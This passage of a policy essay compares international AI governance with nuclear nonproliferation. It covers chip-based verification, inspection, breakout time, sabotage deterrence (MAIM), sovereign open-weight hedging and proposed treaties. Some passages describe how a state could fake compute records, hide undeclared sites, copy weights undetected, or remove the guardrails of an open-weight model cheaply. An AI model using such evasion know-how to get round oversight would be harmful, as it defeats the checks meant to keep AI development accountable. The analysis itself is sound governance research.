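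The records can also be false. A data centre's owner can change what the chips are doing by starting another program, whereas an enrichment plant's owner has to rearrange equipment to make weapons material efficiently. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until there is one, he would exempt some chips from the snapshots, so the guarantee covers only the chips their owner agrees to have monitored.

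An inspector can check a claim that chips are answering customers' questions more easily than a claim that they are modelling the climate, because the model's weights stay the same and can be compared with those of a declared model. But trial-and-error training also consists largely of a model writing answers, so the two can look alike. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that would log a random sample of the data passing between servers, and separate sensors that would record power use. A developer that trained a model while claiming to serve customers would then have to fake both records. The devices would sit outside the chips, so neither side would have to trust the other's chipmaker.

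*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that many such methods would work against a determined cheater, especially as algorithms improve and training spreads across sites. Repeating part of a declared computation provides stronger evidence, but it requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which the paper calls "a tall order".

Undeclared sites are a problem too. Inspectors can search satellite images for heat and power lines, and a registry would show how many chips were missing. But computing leaves no residue like the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors collect by wiping surfaces. Once someone has removed the chips, the only lasting evidence of what they trained is in records such as Shavit's snapshots.

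### Weights don't appear in the balance

Stealing a model by copying it leaves the inventories of weights and chips unchanged, so no calculation like the material balance can reveal the theft. Shavit acknowledges that people could copy the weights from an illegal training run undetected and use them on consumer hardware, and he leaves that problem outside his scheme.

Chip safeguards could therefore help verify that nobody is training a more dangerous model, but they could not track where existing models have gone. The nuclear equivalent would be monitoring centrifuges but not the enriched uranium they produce. Chip safeguards would still be useful to rivals who want assurance that neither is secretly training a much more capable model, but they would do almost nothing to stop a terrorist group from using a model it has already downloaded.

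### Inspection without giving away secrets

The weights, training data and methods that an inspector might want to see are among a developer's most valuable secrets. States raised a similar concern about nuclear plants, and the IAEA can partly address it by treating a commercially sensitive step as a separate material balance area if a state asks. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without watching the process.

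Shavit's hashes similarly let an inspector confirm a match without reading the weights. He also suggests taking selected chips to a neutral site, with the storage drives removed, so that no foreign inspector has to enter the data centre. The transcript is harder to check privately, because somebody has to examine the training data to know what the data contained.

Confidential computing could help with this. The chip runs a program in protected memory that the computer's operator can't read, and signs a statement identifying the program. A checking program approved by both sides could then examine a transcript and report only whether it complied with the rules. Nvidia has offered confidential computing since the H100, mainly for companies to process private data on rented machines. Reassuring a rival government is much harder, because the inspected state has the chips and may have experts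 who can extract their keys. Confidential computing reduces what inspectors need to see, but they would still have to look for tampering.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, where inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for interference with remote monitoring. This would spare universities and most companies from inspections and protect trade secrets reasonably well. But a cut-off of 10,000 chips per site would miss the ten-site run in the table, and after two years of better chips and methods, it would also miss a run at a single site.

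### What an "IAEA for AI" would inherit

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021) describes promotion as the agency's fundamental objective and reports that more than 180 countries have safeguards agreements. The agency's help makes governments more willing to admit inspectors, but an agency that wants an industry to grow may be slow to accuse that industry. An AI agency would have the same conflict and less to offer, since AI has spread without an agency's help.

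The IAEA also depends on states' consent. Each state concludes its own safeguards agreement, and the Additional Protocol is optional. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in India, Israel and Pakistan the agency applied safeguards only to specified items. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, it works under voluntary offer agreements and chooses facilities from a list the state provides. These agreements also allow the state to withdraw material from inspection.

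Copying this arrangement for AI would defeat its purpose, because the two countries whose data centres matter most, the United States and China, are both nuclear-weapon states. An agency that inspected Brazil thoroughly but the United States and China only by invitation would learn little about frontier training. Shavit mentions a better precedent, the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Enforcement would also be difficult, because the IAEA's board can report violations to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there.

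*The Open-Weight Paradox* says that proposals for an AI agency need to specify what the agency would verify, what would trigger closer scrutiny and how its response to violations would escalate. The IAEA has worked out much of this. It schedules routine inspections according to the type of plant and how much material it handles, and can request a special inspection when its information is inadequate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model for inspections under the NPT. In that time, AI chips, methods and the relevant limit would all have changed many times.

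Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both can be right, because controlling the technology's spread is a different problem from constraining frontier development, which still happens at a limited number of large sites.

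An agency could start by counting the chips at the sites that states declare and comparing the total with the manufacturers' sales records. This would require no access to anyone's code. The difference would be an AI version of material unaccounted for. Inspectors could use it to estimate how many chips to look for, but not where to find them.

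## Threshold states and how near is near

Missing chips are more alarming the sooner somebody could use them to train a dangerous model. Nuclear analysts judge missing uranium the same way, and they have terms, such as "threshold state", for countries that could build a bomb but haven't.

Latency is the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons. Hedging is a policy of keeping or enlarging that capacity while putting off the decision to use it. A threshold state is one that could build a weapon quickly. Its breakout time is how long it would need to get enough material for one weapon after deciding to build it.

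Many countries have some latency. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* treats it as the default condition of the nuclear era, and suggests that any power it gives a state depends on a vague "closeness" to the bomb. Owning reactors doesn't bring a country very close, because it can't extract the plutonium from its used fuel without a reprocessing plant. A threshold state has engineers who could design a weapon, and either a working enrichment or reprocessing plant or a stock of material from one.

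### Breakout time

For a country that enriches uranium,

breakout time = separative work needed for one significant quantity ÷ separative work the plant can do in a year

Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. One significant quantity is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, so a plant that can do 6,000 SWU a year would need about 11 months. Starting with enriched uranium would take much less time.

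| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work left | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 11 months |
| Enriched to 4 percent | 670 kg | 1,800 SWU | 3.6 months |
| Enriched to 20 percent | 130 kg | 510 SWU | 1 month |
| Enriched to 60 percent | 42 kg | 130 SWU | 8 days |

These times leave out any rearranging of the centrifuges, and the work of turning the material into a weapon.

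Iran's breakout time shrank without any known decision to build a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium to keep breakout time at about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. With further enrichment, that was enough for about ten bombs, and the plant in the table could enrich enough for the first bomb in about a week. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

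Japan is closer still by this measure. It has over 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, about a thousand significant quantities, so its breakout time is effectively zero. Yet few governments treat Japan as a proliferation danger, because it accepts full inspection and relies on American protection, and has done both for decades. Breakout time measures capability, and other governments worry about it mainly when they already distrust the state's intentions.

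### Bargaining with a bomb that nobody has built

Some states have benefited from stopping short of building a bomb. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) reports that by 1975 American intelligence had noticed several allies using the possibility that they might build one to win concessions from Washington. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had at various times demanded military aid and defence commitments, and Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa. An article in *War on the Rocks* adds that in 1973 Spain showed Henry Kissinger a study concluding that Spain could build a weapon quickly.

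A state that uses its ability to build a bomb as leverage must convince the other side both that it could build one and that it will refrain if it gets what it wants. According to New Books Network's summary of Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), more capacity makes the threat more convincing but the promise less so, and a state does best with just enough. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to bargain this way today because all three can make fissile material.

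Iran tried something similar in 2003, after its secret nuclear work was exposed. Volpe, in a text posted by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), quotes a former spokesman for Iran's negotiators who described seeking "maximum concessions" in return for cooperation. Iran won relief from sanctions in 2015, but ten years later its nearness to a bomb led to airstrikes.

A state hedging with AI would find it harder to make a credible promise of restraint. Iran could ship enriched uranium abroad and let inspectors weigh what was left, but a government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

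### What "near" could mean in AI

The idea of a threshold state could apply to AI in several ways, and they call for different policies.

| Who is near | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A state with chips and talent but no frontier model | A training run | Weeks to months |
| A state that holds the weights of a restricted model | Removal of the restrictions | Hours to days |
| A state close to a decisive capability | Advances that nobody can specify | Unknown |

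Once a state has a model's weights, others have very little warning before it can use the model without restrictions. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* observes that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails with minimal effort. If this meant training the earlier example model, with 400 billion weights, on 10 million more tokens, it would take about 17 hours on one chip, or two hours on a server with eight. A restricted model is therefore more like a finished bomb with a lock on it than a stock of half-enriched uranium, and efforts to prevent its misuse should begin before the state obtains the weights.

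A state with chips and talent is the closest match to a nuclear threshold state. At the rate per chip used earlier, a commercial site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, would have let most countries import about half that many chips, enough to complete the same run in two months. Almost all the warning time has passed once a country owns a large civilian data centre.

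Large enrichment plants have this problem too. A commercial plant with a capacity of 5 million SWU a year does enough enrichment for one bomb in under ten hours. But inspectors' cameras would probably show the operator converting the plant. The weapon would also still have to be built, whereas a data centre's output is close to the finished product.

The state can also take a shortcut like the one in the uranium table by starting from an open-weight model instead of random weights. If further training took a tenth of the compute of a full run, the site would need three days.

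Inexperience is the main thing that could lengthen these times. A country with plenty of chips but no team that has trained a large model might waste several training runs before one worked. Foreign governments could watch for hiring and for failed attempts, but the clearest warning would come earlier, when the country ordered the chips and built the site. That warning would usually be a false alarm, because companies build such sites to sell ordinary computing.

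### Where the measure breaks down

A breakout calculation needs a defined endpoint, and AI has no agreed one. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI is continuous. A model just below any chosen endpoint can do most of what a model just above it can, whereas a state with half the uranium needed for a bomb has no bomb.

Outsiders may not notice when a state or an AI developer crosses the threshold. A nuclear test settles the matter, and seismometers detected India's in 1974 and North Korea's in 2006. But a test isn't essential, since analysts count Israel as a nuclear power although it has never openly tested a weapon. An AI developer can publish its results or keep a new model for internal use.

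Hedging also suits companies less well than governments. Volpe's cases show that a government can gain from a bomb it never builds, but a company that stopped every training run just short of success would have nothing to sell. How near a state is may depend on companies it only partly controls. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control a very powerful AI developed by an American company.

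Finally, the frontier moves, so a state estimated to be six months behind it may still be behind six months later. That is reassuring for a government that wants to keep its lead, but a government that fears a particular weapon would be alarmed that the state could have today's frontier capabilities by then.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Near a decisive capability, the fear is that one state will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that rivals would sabotage any such attempt, and that expecting this would deter states from making one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The argument runs as follows:

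1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that its rivals could not match, and might even escape nuclear deterrence.
2. The rivals can't trust it to hold back, so they will see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They can damage the project, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and most developers have weak security.
4. Each state therefore expects its own bid for dominance to fail, and has less reason to try.

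Hendrycks and his co-authors regard this as the default and think governments can make it safer. They want states to agree on an escalation ladder that goes from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on other targets. They also recommend building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what happens there.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer parallel, because MAIM would stop a project before it finished. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. These precedents offer limited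 support for MAIM. Syria's programme ended, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret one. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do.

Critics doubt that a rival could tell when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also happen faster than spies can report it, or at any of a dozen developers. A government might therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

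Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would help. They are right about the source of the danger, but deterrence still fails if neither side can see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect.

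The red line is also disputed. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this leaves a very short breakout distance between acceptable use and a decisive advantage. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, the United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested where that limit lies.

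That example shows that a vague threat can deter a sudden, destructive act. It is less convincing when applied to research that becomes a little more automated each month, because there may never be a day when the other side has clearly gone too far.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Abecassis notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises he took part in, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. A state that wanted to do more would have to threaten targets outside AI, which makes escalation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival could deter sabotage. If China feared nuclear retaliation for attacking an American data centre, it might prefer to risk American dominance.

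Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it signals alarm and makes the rival spend money on protection instead of research. They argue that if the rival ignores every warning and fortifies its sites, others learn that its intentions are hostile. They doubt that any state would press on in the face of such a response. But a peaceful owner would also fortify a data centre after an attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, and other owners now have good reason to harden theirs.

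James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, disputes the premise that a lead in AI would bring dominance. An attacker could not fully test a plan to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon at once, and the defender could answer with decoys, random movement or bombs smuggled in by sea. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could lose the AI race without being dominated. But Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing everything could still lead to an attack.

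Abecassis would move the red line back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see that line, but as the example of the 100,000-chip site shows, the state drawing it would be threatening ordinary commercial facilities. Demands that Iran stop all enrichment have a similar problem, because they cover reactor fuel as well as bomb material.

Other proposals rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances along with resilience. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. But it seems the safer choice for a government that doubts it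 could recognise a rival's bid in time.

### Hedging against a cut-off

A more immediate worry for many governments is that another country will cut off the AI they use. Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes AI sovereignty as nations' desire to develop, deploy and govern AI on their own terms. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, this once-niche concern is now a widely shared priority.

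The American order of June 2026 created an opportunity for sellers of alternative models. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as one any business could run on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

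Lawfare describes all three announcements as responses to American policy. The order may have affected their timing and wording, but training a large model takes longer than a day, so the work had started before the order. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, that used open weights from the French company Mistral. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had warned that the Diffusion Rule's caps would encourage countries in the middle tier to build modest AI industries of their own and turn to open models.

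How much protection a country gets depends on how much of the technology it holds.

| What the country has | What foreign suppliers can still withhold |
|---|---|
| Access to a hosted foreign model | The whole service, within hours |
| Downloaded weights on its own servers | Newer models and more chips |
| Its own model, trained on imported chips | More chips |
| Its own model and its own chip factories | Some machines and materials |

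Rio's model puts the city in the second row, with a cheap and fairly strong hedge for everyday work, because it can keep using the model whatever Washington or Beijing decides. The model also gives the city some of the leverage Volpe describes, since a buyer with a working alternative can ask American companies for better terms. Unlike a nuclear hedger, the city uses its fallback every day and has no reason to promise to give it up.

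The hedge loses value as newer models appear, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Centre for Future Generations therefore warns Europe that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. A September 2026 article in Lawfare compares the situation to Ethiopia's telephone network, where the government needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over the first. The comparison is a little too gloomy, because weights already on a country's servers keep working without the supplier's help, and the country depends on the supplier only for the next model.

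China may not keep supplying new open-weight models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Chinese officials discussed options with developers in July that went as far as barring public release. The Jamestown Foundation describes Beijing as moving towards a tiered system in which basic models stay free, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones remain in China. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which considers the consequences for other countries, Vivek Chilukuri judged that the draft controls of October signalled a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models.

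Chinese weights were still openly available in early December. If Beijing adopted the tiers, countries that relied on those weights would still receive basic models. To stay near the frontier, they would have to train their own models, which for most would require imported chips, or return to hosted services.

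## Agreement among suppliers and the proposed treaties

Countries that fear losing one supplier of AI look for another. Customers refused by one supplier can do the same, so denial fails when suppliers disagree. How much agreement is needed depends on whether the suppliers sell substitutes or different parts of one product.

Finished AI models are mostly substitutes for each other, so keeping dangerous ones from being published requires every developer that could publish one to hold back. If ten developers could each do so, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of holding back for a year, all ten would hold back only about 60 percent of the time. Leading chips depend on a chain of companies whose parts nobody else can supply, so a single refusal is enough to keep the chips from a buyer. If three such companies each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing a particular buyer,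 at least one would refuse more than 99 percent of the time.

### How the nuclear suppliers came together

Nuclear exporters sold similar products, so a buyer refused by one could turn to another. Brazil wanted enrichment and reprocessing plants along with its reactors. The United States would not sell them, but West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply them as part of a deal for up to eight reactors. France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. Each sale gave the other exporters more reason to think that they would lose business by holding back.

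The Zangger Committee could not solve this, because its role was to interpret the NPT, which France had not joined. India's 1974 nuclear test gave the United States a reason to propose a forum that included France. Seven governments began meeting privately in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, asked for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology but did not forbid it. France backed out of its sale to Pakistan that year. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil, though Brazil completed little of it.

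The Nuclear Suppliers Group still relaxes its rules to suit its members' interests. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, although the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test.

### Why the superpowers could agree

The Soviet Union worked with the United States, its main enemy, on nonproliferation because both wanted fewer nuclear states. Moscow especially feared a West German bomb. It had helped China's nuclear programme until 1959, but the two were rivals by the time China tested a bomb in 1964. Washington worried that an ally with its own bomb would need less American protection and might start a war that the United States would have to join. To reach agreement with Moscow, the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear force in which West Germany would have had a share. In August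 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts of the NPT, with only the article on inspections left blank.

Neither superpower gave up any bombs under the treaty or became weaker relative to the other. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, had asked much more of the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines that plan for lessons about AI.

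In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and its dangerous nuclear plants. No country could veto its own punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of them, the United States would have known how to build more.

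Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, which was to ban bombs and destroy the existing ones first and inspect afterwards. That would have disarmed the United States before it could check on the Soviets. Each order was safe only for the side that proposed it. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

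China's government could see an AI treaty that froze training at today's levels in much the same way. China would have to accept inspection while the United States kept most of the chips.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

The most detailed proposal for an "NPT for AI" is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge sets out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agreement adapts Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspection.

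| Term | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Who joins | At a minimum, the places that dominate the chip supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other states could join by meeting a common standard |
| What members give up | Selling large quantities of leading AI chips to states that fall short of the standard, and letting their own companies train frontier models without oversight |
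| What members get | Access to leading chips, and some assurance about training in other countries |
| Who verifies | An International AI Agency, which would set the standard and audit compliance, helped by a chip registry |
| Penalty | No new chips until the state complies |

The agreement would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so buyers of phones and home computers would not notice it. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company.

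Later versions of the chips might stop working unless a foreign counterparty kept renewing a digital certificate, or might need approval from several parties before starting a large training run. Expelling a state would then affect the chips it already had. But governments that worry about an American cut-off would be reluctant to buy chips with a built-in off switch.

Countries that want to stay near the frontier have a lasting reason to join the agreement, because chips go out of date within years and are hard to stockpile. Belfield expects large importers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to resent the conditions. The agreement can't work without Taiwan, but most governments don't recognise it as a state, and making it a party to a treaty would antagonise China.

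The United States might also fail to qualify. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, American developers had to report their largest training runs. President Trump ended that requirement four months later. In November 2026 he rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A treaty member that secretly trained a forbidden model would risk losing its supply of chips. That is a serious threat to Brazil but not to the United States, because Nvidia is American and Taiwan depends on American protection. The NPT is similarly lenient towards its strongest members, but it was never meant to limit how many bombs they built.

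The United States has approved large chip sales to China while asking its allies to withhold chipmaking machines and memory. The approvals may have had little effect so far, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even so, it is hard to ask the Dutch to give up revenue for a rule that the United States waives when convenient.

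Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside such arrangements. It would then have a strong incentive to supply the states that members refused. Huawei has no chips to spare yet. Once it does, the only penalty for breaking the agreement would be the inconvenience of using Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's.

Belfield replies that the agreement would treat China better than the current controls do, because it offers a way to regain access to chips. That is true, but China would have to open its data centres to an agency dominated by American allies before receiving anything, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over a similar sequence.

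### Two aims with one name

In AI policy, "nonproliferation" can mean keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals, or keeping powerful AI from a rival state. The United States and China can share the first goal, for example by wanting to keep a model for designing pathogens away from terrorists, but they can't share the goal of keeping advanced AI from each other. The NPT avoided this conflict because neither superpower was trying to use the treaty to disarm the other.

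Scholars from both countries have drawn the same distinction. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and national security, known as a Track II dialogue, since 2019, and participants wrote a set of essays about misuse by non-state actors. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, made three proposals:

- The two countries would agree on minimum safeguards for cyber, chemical and biological requests, to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers pick whichever country's models are least restricted.
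- They would share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts.
- They would set up a hotline, partly in case a group disguised its attack to look as if it came from the other country.

Zheng Lefeng agreed that a bilateral deal should aim to restrict non-state actors' access, not to constrain either side's AI development. He wanted to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and thought the deal would have to become multilateral. Qi Haotian added that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap with developing countries. The American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon supported Chan's proposals but doubted that they would be enough while the major powers were preparing to use the same technologies against each other. He suggested that China and Taiwan needed to reach a settlement, but this makes counterterrorism depend on resolving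 one of the hardest disputes in world politics.

Chan's proposals are modest enough to work without much trust, but minimum safeguards do little once a model's weights are public. It is harder for the two countries to agree on which models to withhold.

### When rivalry makes publishing pay

Two countries' common interest in withholding a model doesn't guarantee that both will withhold it. In an invented example, developers in either country could publish a model with a new hacking ability. Publishing is worth $5 billion to the developer's country, and public access to the ability costs each country $6 billion, however many models offer it. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

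| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | US 0, China 0 | US −6, China −1 |
| **US publishes** | US −1, China −6 | US −1, China −1 |

If each side expects the other to withhold, both do best by withholding. But if the Americans expect China to publish, they expect to lose the $6 billion anyway and may as well earn the $5 billion. Each side mainly needs confidence that the other will withhold. Qi's advice to begin with small, well-defined steps makes sense, since each kept promise makes the next one easier to believe.

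Rivalry changes the result. If China also valued the damage to American companies' business at $2 billion, publishing would be worth $7 billion to it, and it would publish regardless of what the Americans did.

This resembles some of the motives that *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) attributes to China. Open models bring Chinese developers attention, investors and staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also undercut expensive American models, which may appeal to leaders who resent the chip controls. And because Chinese developers have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, they benefit from letting other people run the current ones.

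American chip controls, which are meant to hold back a rival, therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish models that anyone can misuse. Lifting the controls might not stop publication, because developers would still have their other motives. But the controls do make counterterrorism harder, and their defenders should take that into account.

Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Better models can help American defenders repair their systems, but a lead doesn't remove the Chinese models from circulation. Treating those models mainly as evidence of a contest also makes it harder to ask Beijing to withhold the next one.

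### Beijing's choice, and the companies'

Chinese policy supports both openness and control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and that AI should remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. He notes that the government could have stopped the release of models such as Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. The draft export catalogue of October, which would license open releases automatically, does not settle the question.

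Beijing might move closer to Washington's view as models become more dangerous. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) in July that China might come to judge its best models too dangerous to publish as they approached the abilities of Claude Mythos. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview on some hacking tests, and its weights are public. If Witzke is right that greater danger will make China more cautious, Beijing either has a higher threshold than Washington for withholding a model or gives more weight to the benefits of publishing it.

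Both governments also have to control companies that profit when their products spread. Nuclear exporters were often companies too, but a reactor took years to sell and build, and governments usually had to license the sale and often helped finance it. An AI developer can publish a model in an afternoon, without a comparable sale or construction project. Developers that host their models have a commercial reason to protect the weights, but they also want as many customers as possible, and Nvidia wants to sell chips to all of these developers.

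A treaty binds companies only if each government passes and enforces its own rules. Developers could also agree among themselves to withhold certain models, but competitors that jointly restrict what they sell may violate antitrust law. Sharing warnings about attackers is easier, because developers would lose few honest customers by doing so.

### What the summits put in writing

Official talks on AI between the United States and China had produced little before 2026. Zheng writes that a first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without substantive results. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls this agreement largely symbolic but sees it as proof that the rivals can agree about unacceptable dangers.

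A summit in Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said such talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose less.

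Xi's visit to Washington in September led to a written commitment. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which is almost identical apart from its name for AI. Neither version limits chips, weights or the publication of models. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

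The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. An agreement about how armies use AI also doesn't prevent others from acquiring it.

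Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls stayed unresolved. The American rule on rented chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met. No public report of the AI exchange planned for November seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

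## Denial as a way to buy time

No treaty limits who may train or publish a frontier model, so a government or company that withholds one can usually expect only a delay. The delay can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare if they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

### Toner's argument

In 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, examined the usual case for denial in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She breaks it into five steps:

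1. AI is getting much better, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make it far easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon.
3. Enough people want to do such things that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could be catastrophic.
5. Only a strict nonproliferation regime can manage the risk.

Toner accepts the first four claims and thinks the fifth is probably wrong. A policy aimed at the frontier, such as limiting who can build the largest computing clusters, requires monitoring only a few developers. But preventing misuse means withholding a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, and that ability gets cheaper to develop every year after it first appears.

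She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more intrusive and less effective. In AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

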